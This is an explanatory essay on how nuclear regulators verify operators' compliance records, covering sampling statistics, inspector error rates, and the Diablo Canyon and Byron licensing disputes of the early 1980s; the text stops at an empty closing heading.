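# Sampling or full verification when an operator's compliance records cannot be trusted

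## How regulators rely on records, and what a sample can show

Compliance verification is how a regulator establishes that an operator meets the conditions for running something hazardous, such as a reactor or a gas pipeline. The regulator does little of the testing itself. The operator tests its own welds and pumps and records the results, and the regulator reads some of the records and inspects some of the equipment they cover. A compliance record is any document that an operator keeps or submits to show that it met a requirement, such as a test log, an inspection sheet or a design calculation. Governments are now in much the same position with developers of artificial intelligence models, which publish reports on their own safety tests.

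Regulators can rely on an operator's records as long as those records are trustworthy. When a regulator finds that some are not, it has usually seen only a small selection, and someone must decide what to believe about the rest. Checking every record is sometimes the right response, depending on how the records went wrong and on some fairly simple probability.

### Why regulators read instead of testing

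Regulators rely on records partly because of cost, since a power reactor contains far more welds, valves and cables than any inspectorate could examine. Some checks are also possible only during construction. An inspector can measure a weld before the builders pour concrete around it, but afterwards the inspection sheet may be the only evidence left of its condition. Finally, the operator is responsible for safety, and that responsibility would become less clear if the regulator did the operator's checking.

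The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, inspects "only small samples of licensee activities in any particular area", according to its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the policy in force since 1 July 2026. Every plant receives a baseline set of inspections. The NRC considers the results alongside performance indicators, which the plants report themselves, and sends extra inspectors only when the indicators, an inspection or an event points to a problem. Inspectors hand minor findings back to the plant, which tracks them in its own corrective action programme.

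According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a vote on 25 March 2026, together with changes from 2025 and proposals for security inspections, cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%. The commission's reason was that the plants perform better than they did in 2000. That may well be true, but with fewer inspection hours the NRC relies more on what the plants report.

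NRC policy ranks watching the work above reading procedures or records. An older procedure, which the NRC (1994) enclosed in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman, illustrates this. When a plant takes a component out of service, workers hang a tag on it and enter it in a log. The procedure had inspectors compare the log with the tags on the control panels. Once a month they also picked two safety-related entries and checked whether the tags hung on the right breakers, switches and valves, bearing in mind that somebody might have worked on the wrong unit. Two entries a month is a tiny sample, but it is useful because it compares the records with the equipment itself.

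### Four ways for a record to fail

When a record is missing, reading more files will not help, and someone has to examine the item itself. In one construction case in the NRC's files, engineers listed the steel members without inspection records inside masonry walls and slabs. They planned to inspect 50 of the column and beam connections on the list, and 50 more if any of those failed. Sampling the hardware in place of the missing records is sensible if the records vanished for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. It is much less sensible if the crew that skipped the paperwork also skipped the inspection.

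A record can also be wrong through carelessness, as when a clerk miscopies a figure or an inspector fills in the wrong line. Such errors tend to be scattered, and the evidence needed to correct them often still exists, so a sample gives a fair picture of how common they are. According to the entry for the NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant QA Records Corrective Action Program Plan* (2008), the plan for correcting quality assurance records at Watts Bar, a nuclear plant in Tennessee, relied on statistical sampling with a 95/5 criterion. That usually means 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the items are bad.

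A different problem arises when configuration documents no longer match the system. These are the drawings, settings and specifications that describe how it is built and set up. Each may have been accurate when an engineer signed it, but then a fitter replaced a valve or somebody changed a setting, and nobody updated the documents. A drawing and an operating procedure can agree with each other and both be out of date. Someone therefore has to check the equipment itself, and the best places to look are where the plant has changed.

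Finally, someone can forge a record by writing up a test that never took place or by altering a result. The forger can make the supporting papers agree, so their consistency proves very little, and can keep false entries out of the places inspectors usually look. The remedy is evidence outside the forger's control, such as a fresh measurement or a copy held by another company. Forgery also damages trust in everything else the same person signed, much more than a copying error does.

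Regulators seldom know at the start why an operator's records are unreliable. A gap in the files can result from a flood, carelessness or deliberate destruction. The first round of checking is therefore partly a search for the cause, and a regulator that settles on a remedy before finding it may choose the wrong one.

### The arithmetic of a random sample

In a random sample, the checker selects items by chance, and each item has a known probability of selection. The checker can then use the results to draw conclusions about the unexamined items, with a stated margin of error.

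Suppose there are N items, of which d are faulty, and a checker draws n of them at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the faults is

C(N − d, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The top of the fraction counts the samples that contain only sound items, and the bottom counts all possible samples. In the approximation on the right, each fault has a chance of 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample, and all d faults must be left out. One minus the result is the detection probability, the chance of finding at least one fault. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, uses the exact formula to plan searches for contamination in buildings, and its *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)* extends the formula to any finite set of items.

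If a checker reads 100 of 1,000 inspection sheets and ten of the 1,000 are wrong, the chance of missing all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If only one sheet is wrong, the chance of missing it is 90%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten wrong sheets, the checker must read 258. If only one is wrong, the checker must read 950, because the chance of finding it equals the share of sheets read.

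Often the question is how common faults are, rather than whether a particular item is faulty. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) plans its sampling for this with a simpler formula. Its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives the chance of finding at least one violation as 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the true violation rate and n is the number of items sampled. If v is 5% and n is 59, the chance that all 59 items are sound is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So if 5% or more of the items were faulty, a clean sample of 59 would turn up less than one time in twenty, which statisticians express as 95% confidence that under 5% are faulty. The total number of items hardly affects this result, provided it is large, but ruling out a lower rate takes a much larger sample: 299 clean items for 1%, and 2,995 for one in a thousand. The need for such large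 samples also limits what tests can establish about rare behaviour in an AI model.

The American nuclear industry wrote almost exactly this calculation into a procedure. Several utilities had formed the Nuclear Construction Issues Group to settle disputes at reactor construction sites. The group's *Sampling Plan for Visual Reinspection of Welds* (1985) covers welds that inspectors have already accepted but that somebody, perhaps the NRC, has since questioned. Its stated purpose is to settle the matter without reinspecting every weld. Under the simpler of its two versions, inspectors check 58 randomly chosen welded connections or components, and the whole population passes if all 58 do. In a very large population, a sample of 58 gives 94.9% confidence, which the group evidently considered close enough to 95%.

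If 20 of 2,000 connections are bad, a random sample of 58 will include none of them about 55% of the time, so this population would pass more often than not. A clean sample would not rule out even 90 bad connections with great confidence. That uncertainty may be tolerable for a steel frame that spreads its load over many welds, but a clean sample is weak evidence of safety when any one component could cause an accident.

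### When the checker looks and misses

Everything so far holds only if the checker recognises a fault on seeing it. PNNL lists this openly among the conditions for its formula: no false positives and no false negatives. Real checking is worse than that. Let q be the chance that a check recognises a fault in the item it examines. The chance of missing every fault then becomes roughly

(1 − qn/N)^d

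The table gives this chance for 1,000 items, first with perfect recognition and then with q at 0.8.

| Items checked | Ten faults, q = 1 | One fault, q = 1 | Ten faults, q = 0.8 | One fault, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 90% | 43% | 92% |
| 258 | 5% | 74% | 10% | 79% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 950 | almost 0 | 5% | almost 0 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | 20% |

The bottom row shows that full verification is a very good way to learn that a problem exists but a much weaker way to certify that none remains. With ten faults and q at 0.8, a full check is practically certain to find at least one fault, but it finds all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). On average, it misses two.

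At the extreme, q is zero because the check cannot detect the fault. Suppose a contractor invents a pressure test and enters the same made-up figure in both the log and the summary. An auditor who compares the two will find that they agree, and even checking all 1,000 files this way would not reveal the invention.

In clinical trials, monitors compare database entries with the patients' notes at the hospital, a practice known as source data verification. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports an emerging consensus that verifying 100% of the entries is an inefficient way to find discrepancies. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, noted at the outset that no empirical evidence suggested verification would alter the comparison between treatments. For fraud in particular,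 *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* favours centrally run statistical checks, citing a growing consensus that they are more likely to detect anomalies than verification against source documents. This is probably because a doctor who invents a patient can write matching notes, but will find it harder to make the invented values vary as real ones do. Visits are still useful, however. The monitors in the academic study feared that they were missing systematic errors, and even serious breaches of patients' rights, because they could afford so few visits.

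Most checks catch some defects but not all, and quality-control researchers have measured how many. In simple accept-or-reject tasks, people can get their error rate down to about one in a thousand. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* puts the typical error rate for more complex tasks at 20% to 30%, with missed defects much more common than false alarms. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that people who inspect every item in a run of machined products identify 50% to 80% of the defective ones, and that reaching the upper end takes considerable training.

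Inspectors make many errors even in high-stakes work. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See tested 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex on 140 parts with eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, against an industry average of 80%, but also rejected 35% of the good ones. If those rates carried over to 1,000 items with ten faulty ones, an inspector would reject eight or nine faulty items and nearly 350 sound ones, and someone would have to recheck them all.

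An average detection rate can also hide a type of defect that inspectors usually miss. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a slide presentation made while that research was under way, reports from the earlier literature that no defect is detected by all inspectors. Its own preliminary detection rates ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the type of defect. Where q is 0.1, a check of every item finds one fault in ten.

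Two independent checks that each catch 80% of faults would together catch 96%, and would catch all ten faults about two times in three. But this requires the second inspector's misses to be unrelated to the first's. See tried a more limited arrangement in which a second inspector re-examined only the items the first felt unsure about, so defects the first had confidently passed never reached the second. She was hopeful about it in her preliminary slides, but in the finished study she found it neither effective nor efficient.

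These numbers come from people looking at metal parts, so they don't transfer directly to engineers reviewing design calculations. Colin Drury, who co-wrote the review, regards auditing as inspection applied to systems, which makes similar weaknesses plausible in audits, though the numbers don't measure them. Checking the equipment in person does not raise q to one either. The NRC warned in its old procedure that both inspectors and plant staff have difficulty judging a valve's position by eye, and that trying to close a valve does not always reveal that it is stuck open.

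### Who draws the sample, and what follows a fault

A random sample is drawn from a list called the sampling frame. An item missing from the list cannot be selected, however large the sample. Under the Nuclear Construction Issues Group's plan, an engineer appointed by the plant's owner decides which welds form the population and which of their features to reinspect, and management selects the sample. If a chosen weld is too hard to reach, the inspector substitutes another at random. Each of these rules has practical reasons, but together they give the party whose work is in question a great deal of control over what is inspected. If the worst welds are hard to reach, the statistics will leave them out and describe only the accessible ones.

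Many regulators use judgement samples instead of random ones. A judgement sample consists of items that experts pick because they seem important or likely to be wrong. The NRC tells its inspectors to choose a "smart" sample, concentrated on whatever could pose the greatest risk to the public. The reasoning is that if a plant handles its most significant items properly, its processes work. A skilled inspector will find more faults this way than by sampling at random. But nobody can calculate the fault rate among the remaining items from a judgement sample, and the items that experts consider important may be the ones the operator handles most carefully.

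A vertical slice is a judgement sample in which the checkers follow one system from the requirement through the design calculations and drawings to the installed equipment. This suits records that no longer match the real configuration, because at each level the checkers compare a document with something other than its own copies. How far the findings apply to neighbouring systems depends on what the systems share. A wrong method in the design office that served them all is evidence about every one of them, unlike a slip by a single fitter.

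An expansion rule sets in advance which findings require the checker to enlarge the sample. Under the second version of the weld plan, inspectors work in stages, starting with 64 items. If they find no discrepancies, the population passes. If they find one or two, the project may draw 50 more items, and then possibly another 50, for a total of 164. If they find three or more at any stage, engineers must assess each bad weld and look for a root cause. The project has to choose between the two versions before it starts and may not switch afterwards, so nobody can change the rules once results come in.

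The plan is less strict about what counts as failure. The population still passes if an engineer finds that every discrepant weld found can carry its load and the search for a root cause turns up no general problem. Otherwise, the project decides on corrective action, which "may include" reinspecting everything, or only the part that the root cause affects. Full verification is therefore a possible last step that depends on engineering judgement.

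Critics of an operator, and occasionally regulators, have often wanted to inspect directly instead of relying on its records. One of their three main demands is to examine every item in a defined set. The case for this is strongest where a single fault could do serious harm and the check is good at recognising faults. Full checking still depends on a complete list of the items.

Another demand is to reject sampling altogether, so that even a clean sample does not count as evidence about the items outside it. The operator must then test, replace or do without any item that lacks its own proof. People tend to make this demand after a fraud, but fraud alone does not quite justify it. A forger cannot predict a truly random draw, and a physical test of the items drawn does not rely on his paperwork. Inspectors of nuclear material have for decades sized their samples on the assumption that a government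 may be cheating. The objection to sampling is stronger when the operator controls the list from which the sample is drawn, or when the only available check is another of his documents.

The most drastic demand is re-licensing. Every permission rests on a licensing basis, the requirements and commitments on which the regulator granted it. In re-licensing, the regulator suspends, refuses or reopens the permission, and the operator must prove its case again. This moves the cost and the burden of proof to the operator. But the new records come from the same company, so re-licensing achieves little unless somebody else checks them or the operator changes how it makes them.

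How much a regulator must verify depends on the standard it has to meet. For American reactors, that standard is reasonable assurance, which means adequate confidence in safety rather than certainty. The NRC holds that its baseline inspections, together with the indicators that plants report, are enough to meet it.

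## Diablo Canyon, 1981 to 1984: the demand to check the whole design is refused

Diablo Canyon is a two-reactor nuclear power station on the Californian coast. On 22 September 1981 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, obtained a licence to load fuel into Unit 1 and run it at up to 5% of full power. About a week later the company discovered that its designers had used the wrong seismic spectra for some equipment and piping in the containment, the building around the reactor. A seismic spectrum specifies how hard an earthquake would shake a given part of the plant.

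NRC staff then found serious weaknesses in the company's design quality assurance, the system of reviews, signatures and audits that should catch such mistakes. On 19 November the Commission suspended the licence. The company could correct the errors it knew about, but its signatures were now weak evidence that the rest of the design was sound. The case eventually went to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the NRC. In its decision, ALAB-763 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984), the Board recalled its earlier finding of "substantial uncertainty whether any particular structure, system or component" met its design criteria.

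To get the licence back, the company had to complete an Independent Design Verification Program covering the seismic work that outside contractors had done before June 1978. A staff letter of the same day also required verification of the contractors' non-seismic work, their later work and the company's own internal design before Unit 1 could go above low power. The company first hired Robert L. Cloud Associates to run the programme. Because that firm had already done substantial work for the company, the Commission insisted that Teledyne Engineering Services take charge, although Cloud Associates kept the seismic review.

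### The seismic sample becomes a full redesign

The verifiers began by comparing samples of the original seismic calculations with the criteria in the licence application. They used engineering judgement to choose the samples and opened a file whenever something did not match, according to *Testimony on Behalf of the Independent Design Verification Program* (Cooper, Cloud and colleagues, 1983). They opened about 300 files in all, many of which turned out not to concern errors. They graded the confirmed errors by whether the item broke a design criterion and whether the plant needed a physical change, but not by how dangerous the error was.

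The early findings showed that the problems were more widespread than the company had thought. In the summer of 1982 the company decided, partly to save time, to review the seismic design of everything related to safety. It and Bechtel, an engineering firm, redid nearly all of that design. The verifiers stopped sampling the old calculations and sampled the new ones, reading about 200 packages in detail. (The NRC used a similar division of labour at Millstone in the 1990s, where the operator checked everything and an outsider checked a sample.) The redesign led to thousands of minor modifications, mainly to steel frames and supports. One changed spectrum can affect hundreds of supports, so there were fewer separate mistakes than modifications.

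Even in this phase the engineers did not recalculate every item. The plant's instrument tubing hangs on supports of a few basic designs, each repeated many times. The engineers analysed 88 supports, picked to include the worst cases. Two failed because of their particular cantilevered shape, so the engineers checked every tubing support in the plant for that shape and found no other bad ones.

Those 88 supports were a judgement sample, but the engineers could still learn something from them about the supports they had not analysed. If the supports under the worst conditions hold, similar supports under easier conditions should hold too. This inference doesn't require a random sample, but the engineers must know what makes a support weak.

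### Three systems and five generic concerns

Nobody redid the whole non-seismic design. The verifiers chose whose work to consider from the company's list of 61 contractors with safety-related work at the plant. They dropped 43 whose contribution to the final design they thought insignificant, and nine others, including Teledyne and Cloud Associates themselves, for particular reasons.

Another was Western Canada Hydraulic Laboratories, which the verifiers left out because the NRC had audited it separately. The plant's local opponents objected that the laboratory had no compliant quality assurance programme when it did the work, and that the NRC's audit did not seem to have covered Diablo Canyon. Because the laboratory was outside the sampling frame, no choice of sample could have revealed any mistakes it made.

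The verifiers then checked three systems in full: the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the main supply fails; the control-room ventilation system, which protects the operators' air; and the 4,160-volt system, which powers safety equipment. Different engineering groups in the company had designed the three systems, and each design had to satisfy several sets of criteria. Auxiliary feedwater also appears often in the accident sequences that dominate risk studies.

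For each system, the verifiers listed the licensing criteria, traced who had designed what, and checked the mechanical, electrical and control design against the criteria. They also checked in the plant whether the equipment matched the drawings. Each of these reviews was a vertical slice. When an error looked as though it might recur elsewhere, the verifiers called it a generic concern and had the company look for it in all the safety-related systems it had designed, which they called a horizontal slice.

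In one example, a contractor had calculated how hot the rooms around a broken steam pipe would become, since equipment in those rooms has to survive the heat. The verifiers repeated the calculation with their own computer program and their own data from the plant drawings, and got higher temperatures and pressures. The contractor's program could not properly represent adjoining rooms. Because the contractor had also used it for other parts of the plant, the company had to redo all the calculations made with the program, and the verifiers reviewed about a dozen of the new ones.

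The five generic concerns were the conditions after a pipe break, the choice of design pressures and temperatures, the backup power for shared systems, the separation of duplicate circuits, and jets from broken pipes inside the containment. The company also reviewed how part of each remaining system functioned. The non-seismic work led to only a few modifications, all minor, such as rerouted circuits and stronger doors.

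### The statisticians object

The Governor of California and a group of local opponents asked the Appeal Board to reopen the licensing case. The local group, called the joint intervenors in the record, included San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace. The Board agreed in April 1983. The company conceded that its design quality assurance had been deficient and saw no point in arguing about it. The remaining question was whether the verification could substitute for that quality assurance. The hearing opened near the plant on 31 October and lasted fifteen days.

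The intervenors called two statisticians, Peter Kempthorne of Harvard and Francisco Samaniego of the University of California, Davis. In *Direct Testimony of Dr. Peter J. Kempthorne and Dr. Francisco J. Samaniego* (1983), they argued that nobody can validly extend the results of a judgement sample to the work outside it. The verifiers had concluded that the whole plant conformed to its licence application. The statisticians said this conclusion had no scientific validity as far as it relied on samples. They also criticised the plan for letting engineers decide which departures were "significant" after seeing the results, without explicit criteria.

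They proposed stratified random sampling instead of a full check, and said that with large enough samples it could settle whether the design conformed. In this method, engineers divide the design work into groups of similar items and then draw items at random from each group. Engineers would still use their judgement to define the groups and set the precision needed.

George Apostolakis, a risk analyst at the University of California, Los Angeles, testified for the Governor. In *Direct Testimony of George Apostolakis* (Apostolakis, 1983), he pointed out that a licensing decision normally depends on whether the design complies with the NRC's criteria, which a reviewer can establish by checking the whole design and fixing the errors. Checking a sample establishes only how probable it is that the design complies, so anyone who relies on the result accepts that some departures may remain. He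 knew of no nuclear plant that had received a licence on the basis of a sample used in place of failed quality assurance.

This change meant accepting some undetected errors, so the regulator needed to know roughly how many remained and how many were tolerable. Apostolakis said the programme could not estimate the first figure, and he had seen no attempt to set the second. He also noted that meeting the criteria normally gives reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, but at Diablo Canyon there would be only reasonable assurance that the criteria had been met.

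In the three systems, the verifiers had found errors that fell outside the five generic concerns, and had called them random. He then argued that if the three systems were representative of the plant, similar errors remained in the others, and if they were not, the verifiers knew almost nothing about the others and had no basis for confidence in them.

The horizontal slices make the first half of this dilemma less serious, because they should have removed errors of the five generic kinds from the other systems, leaving only the random ones. Apostolakis doubted that all the errors classed as random really were. Three of the files concerned misused computer programs, but the verifiers had declined to call this a generic concern because the programs and the types of error differed. His suspicion was reasonable, since a habit of misusing programs could easily show up in different programs.

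He also questioned the choice of complex systems for the sample, because managers may have given the hardest work to their best engineers. In that case, the sample would make the rest of the plant look better than it was. According to one earlier study he cited, design errors caused 36% of 490 failures at American reactors, most often because designers had failed to foresee certain conditions. A checker who chooses a sample by judgement can't easily target problems that nobody has foreseen.

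### The verifiers' reply and the demand for everything

Cooper and colleagues answered that they had never intended to sample statistically. Their confidence came from understanding how the company designed the plant. They had covered every internal group responsible for the non-seismic systems and followed up anything that might recur. They accepted that errors remained, since no reasonable programme would find them all, but thought significant ones very unlikely.

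They had originally promised to have a statistical expert evaluate the finished programme, but decided this was unnecessary, in particular because NRC staff had called rigorous statistical techniques "largely inappropriate for a design verification program". But the staff had earlier told the Commission that whoever ran the programme should expand its use of sampling criteria as far as possible, according to a statement quoted in the findings that Joint Intervenors (1983) asked the Board to adopt.

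The company eventually hired an expert, Stan Kaplan, who used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising an initial probability in light of evidence. He calculated a low probability that any significant error remained. According to the intervenors, all the witnesses conceded that his result depended mostly on the initial probability, which the company's project team had supplied. Using different starting assumptions, the intervenors calculated a 23% chance that a safety-significant error remained. Their figure deserves no more trust than Kaplan's, because the evidence from the plant was too weak to outweigh either side's starting assumptions.

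Unlike their statisticians, the intervenors wanted the entire non-seismic design reviewed. They argued that a working quality assurance programme checks every design document, so a substitute that checked fewer could not give equal assurance. William Cooper, the programme's manager, had agreed that reviewing a system gives a much stronger basis for confidence than extrapolating to it.

Nobody could say for certain how much of the design the programme had covered. One company witness gave figures between 50% and 80%, depending on how he counted. The company had said the programme covered three systems out of ten, but by the verifiers' way of counting it was three out of 21.

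The intervenors' best argument concerned the cause of the errors. The company maintained that seismic design was a special case, partly because it had to reanalyse the plant for a large earthquake on the nearby Hosgri fault. But an NRC witness agreed that the root cause of the design errors was management's failure to recognise the need for rigorous quality assurance, and the same managers had overseen the non-seismic work. A company witness even testified that the best people had worked on the seismic side. If poor management caused the errors, finding them in the seismic work is a reason to distrust the non-seismic work too.

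However, the verifiers had examined the non-seismic work directly and found much less to correct. That is real evidence, but it comes from a sample, and the dispute was about how far that sample's results could be generalized.

### What a random sample could have settled

Random selection would not have made a sample of three systems reliable. If two of the 21 systems had contained a serious fault, three systems drawn at random would have missed both about 73% of the time. If seven had been faulty, the draw would still have missed all seven 27% of the time. The random sample that Kempthorne and Samaniego had in mind would have needed to include many smaller items, such as individual calculations, from across all the systems.

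The intervenors reported Kaplan as saying that 40 departures from the licensing criteria could remain undetected. Suppose the design consisted of 10,000 calculations, 40 of them departures. Checkers using a better sample, 1,000 calculations chosen at random, would miss all 40 only about 1.5% of the time, provided they recognised a departure when they saw it. On average they would find four, enough for a rough estimate of the total. But if only one of the 40 were dangerous, they would miss it nine times in ten.

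The two statisticians were right that random sampling could have measured how common departures were, but they were wrong to suggest that it could establish conclusively whether the design conformed. Apostolakis was more careful on this point. Only a full check could have come close to establishing conformance, and even full checks miss some faults.

The statisticians also went too far in dismissing judgement samples. As the case of the tubing supports shows, engineers can reason from selected cases to the rest when they know which cases are worst. The verifiers had no such argument for reasoning from the three non-seismic systems to the other 18. Cooper and Cloud themselves testified that nobody could tell in advance where design errors were most likely. The statisticians' objection therefore holds for the non-seismic design, because the verifiers had good evidence about the three systems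 and the five generic concerns but only their professional opinion about the rest.

### The Appeal Board accepts errors it cannot count

The Appeal Board ruled for the company on 20 March 1984. It took its test from the NRC's quality assurance rules, which require "adequate confidence" that a safety-related item will perform satisfactorily in service. The Board reasoned that if the verification provided this confidence, there was reasonable assurance that the plant could operate without endangering the public. The company had to prove its position on each factual issue by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the position had to be more likely right than wrong.

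The seismic part was easy to decide because the company had reviewed essentially the whole design, which in the Board's view removed any reasonable argument about statistical samples. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's text of the decision, the Board also thought this work had received measurably more scrutiny than ordinary quality assurance could have given it. The Board accepted the sample of tubing supports because the designs were so repetitive.

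For the non-seismic design, the Board held the company to a standard of reasonable assurance, not absolute certainty. Pacific Gas and Electric (1984), an interested party, quoted the Board's central passage with approval in its answer to the petitions against the ruling. The Board wrote that reasonable assurance is "not numerically quantifiable into expressions of probability of errors or error rates". It would instead examine whether the scope and quality of the verification were sufficient, and it found the statistical evidence of little use for that purpose.

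This is a sufficient legal answer to Apostolakis's request for an acceptable error rate, since no rule required one, but it leaves his question about the unsampled systems unanswered. Even if a tribunal declines to quantify its confidence, it needs a reason to extend that confidence from three systems to the others.

The Board accepted that some errors very likely remained, but reasoned that they were probably harmless. In a footnote that became central to the later argument, it observed that the opponents' own witnesses thought it extremely unlikely that any of these errors were significant for safety. That concession was damaging, but it was expert opinion rather than measurement, and Apostolakis had warned in his written testimony that experts tend to underestimate such risks. In one study, he and his colleagues had found that equipment at a nuclear plant failed substantially more often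 than the experts had predicted.

He had also said that the only practical way he knew to judge the significance of an error was a probabilistic risk assessment, which works through the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. Nobody made one for the errors at Diablo Canyon. The verifiers had not analysed the errors they found for safety significance. Cooper feared that doing so would distract them from their task of checking compliance with the licence criteria. The company had testimony that none of the known errors would have stopped a structure or system from doing its safety job. But concluding that the unknown errors were equally harmless required assuming that the three systems were representative, which the statisticians had disputed.

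For Unit 1, the Board concluded that the company had corrected any significant design deficiencies caused by its defective quality assurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1984) restated this conclusion in an order that June. The Board made no finding on Unit 2, where the verifiers had played no direct part and the company was still reviewing the design itself.

### The petitions for review

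The intervenors and the Governor both asked the Commissioners to overturn the decision. According to the company's answer, the intervenors objected that the Board had found reasonable assurance while conceding that undetected errors doubtless existed. They also objected to the Board's focus on "significant and substantive" requirements, which seemed to excuse departures from lesser ones. The Governor complained that the Board had replaced the established standard with "unbridled discretion". He argued that under adequate quality assurance a second engineer would have reviewed the entire design, so the verifiers or the company should have done the same.

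The company replied that its opponents were demanding perfection, which would prevent any plant from ever obtaining a licence. This was a fair answer to anyone who wanted proof that no departure remained, but a weaker one to the Governor, who was asking for the amount of checking that a properly run project would have had from the start. To his demand, the company also answered that a second-engineer review had taken place at Diablo Canyon, and that the Commission's order had asked only for "a suitable number and type" of sample calculations. The point about the order is legally strong. The point about the review is less reassuring if it referred to the original design, because that review had missed the errors that led to the company losing its licence.

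The Commissioners knew about the statistical objections well before the petitions reached them. Zerbe (1983) had sent them both sides' testimony in *Diablo Canyon License Suspension*, a paper from the NRC's policy evaluation office for a meeting on 28 October 1983. The California Public Utilities Commission (1988) records that the NRC partly restored the low-power licence in 1983 and fully restored it in 1984. On 20 August 1984, the Commissioners declined to review ALAB-763 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Order (CLI-84-14)*, 1984). They attached one reservation, on the unrelated matter of how the company classified its equipment, and gave no view on sampling. Commissioner James Asselstine disapproved the order.

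## Byron, 1984: a licence refused over contractors' work, then granted after reinspection

Commonwealth Edison was completing Byron, a two-reactor station about seventeen miles from Rockford, Illinois, when the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board denied the company an operating licence on 13 January 1984. The Board, the panel of three judges that first hears such cases, ruled two months before the Appeal Board accepted the verification at Diablo Canyon. Nobody had found a serious defect at Byron, and the company had won on seven of the eight disputed issues, but it lost on quality assurance.

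In the spring of 1982, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) team inspected the Byron construction site. According to the NRC's text of the board's later decision, the team found fault with how the site contractors assessed new inspectors, what standards they applied and how they documented each certification. Records signed by poorly qualified inspectors might have been unreliable, so the finding cast doubt on records going back to the start of construction in 1976. The contractors certified inspectors under stricter rules from 30 September 1982, but this did not resolve the doubt about earlier work.

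The board thought these failures were widespread, but it based its refusal on two contractors. Hatfield Electric, which installed the electrical systems, had a long history of poor quality assurance and inadequate records. About half of its inspectors needed retesting, and half needed more on-the-job training. The board had similar but milder criticisms of Hunter Corporation, the piping contractor.

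Its harshest finding concerned Systems Control Corporation, an electrical equipment supplier whose quality assurance programme it called fraudulent. But this was not why it refused the licence, because it believed the company was having all of Systems Control's work reinspected. It left the results to NRC staff, as it did for the ventilation contractor. The company was checking only a sample of Hatfield's and Hunter's work.

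The staff could not tell the board whether that sample would settle the matter, and offered to judge the results itself after the hearing. The board held that it could not legally hand the decision to the staff, because the plant's opponents, among them the Rockford League of Women Voters, were entitled to have it made in a hearing. The board left the company free to try again.

The company appealed. On 7 May 1984 the Appeal Board, in decision ALAB-770, agreed that the evidence did not yet support a licence. But it held that the judges should have waited for the results of the reinspection, and it sent the case back to them. They had to decide whether Hatfield's and Hunter's inspectors were competent and could therefore "be presumed to have uncovered any construction defects of possible safety consequence". They also had to decide whether the company had properly resolved the defects the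 reinspection found. The judges added a third contractor, Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory, which did independent testing for the company.

### Inspectors as the unit of the sample

The company sampled inspectors instead of welds or cables because the doubt was about the inspectors' training. If a contractor trains an inspector badly, the inspector's mistakes can affect everything he signs, and a check of his work should reveal them.

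For each contractor, the company listed the inspectors in order of certification and took every fifth name. William Forney, the NRC's senior resident inspector at Byron, then added the first name on each list and two to four others whose qualifications looked weak. The resulting sample combined systematic and judgement selection, and included 27% of Hatfield's inspectors, 26% of Hunter's and 27% of Pittsburgh's. An inspector normally needed at least 50 repeatable inspections to be eligible, or 25 at Pittsburgh.

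Newly certified inspectors then repeated each selected inspector's first 90 days of inspections. The company and the NRC staff reasoned that poor training would show most clearly in that period, before experience could make up for it. The reinspectors checked every safety-related item that they could trace to the original inspector, reach without extensive dismantling and still examine in its original condition. If necessary, workers put up scaffolding or stripped paint, insulation and fireproofing.

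An inspector passed if reinspectors agreed with at least 95% of his decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions and materials. The threshold was 90% for visual weld inspections, which take more judgement. If he fell short, the reinspectors repeated his next 90 days of inspections in that category. If he failed again, they checked all his remaining accessible work of that kind, and the company enlarged the sample of his contractor's inspectors by up to half. If he had no later work to check, the company classed his competence as indeterminate and tested the next inspector on the list.

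The reinspection began in March 1983. Reinspectors checked more than 202,000 points across all eight contractors in the programme, which took over 80,000 hours of inspection and another 160,000 hours of support.

### The results

All the sampled inspectors from the three contractors in the hearing passed on objective matters. On welds, five inspectors missed the 90% threshold, one from Hatfield, one from Hunter and three from Pittsburgh. Four of them had no later work to check, so the reinspectors checked substitutes, who passed. The fifth, from Pittsburgh, also missed the threshold on work from his second 90 days. The reinspectors therefore checked the rest of his work and tested four more of Pittsburgh's weld inspectors, all of whom passed.

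Sargent & Lundy, the engineering firm that had designed the plant, assessed the discrepancies in Hatfield's and Hunter's work.

| | Hatfield | Hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Reinspections | 87,783 | 73,349 |
| Discrepancies first reported | 3,661 | 793 |
| Within design limits after all | 1,251 | 639 |
| Minor, in the engineers' judgement | 2,010 | 75 |
| Assessed by calculation | 400 | 79 |
| Significant for the design | 0 | 0 |

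The judges were sceptical at first that so many discrepancies could all be harmless. They came to accept it because designers leave generous margins. Designers often size a whole group of connections for the most heavily loaded one, and choose bolts and hangers from a limited range of sizes, often larger than needed. But the judges also saw that the margins made the results weaker evidence of the inspectors' competence, because the larger the margins, the less skill an inspector needs to avoid missing a defect that matters.

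### What an agreement rate measures

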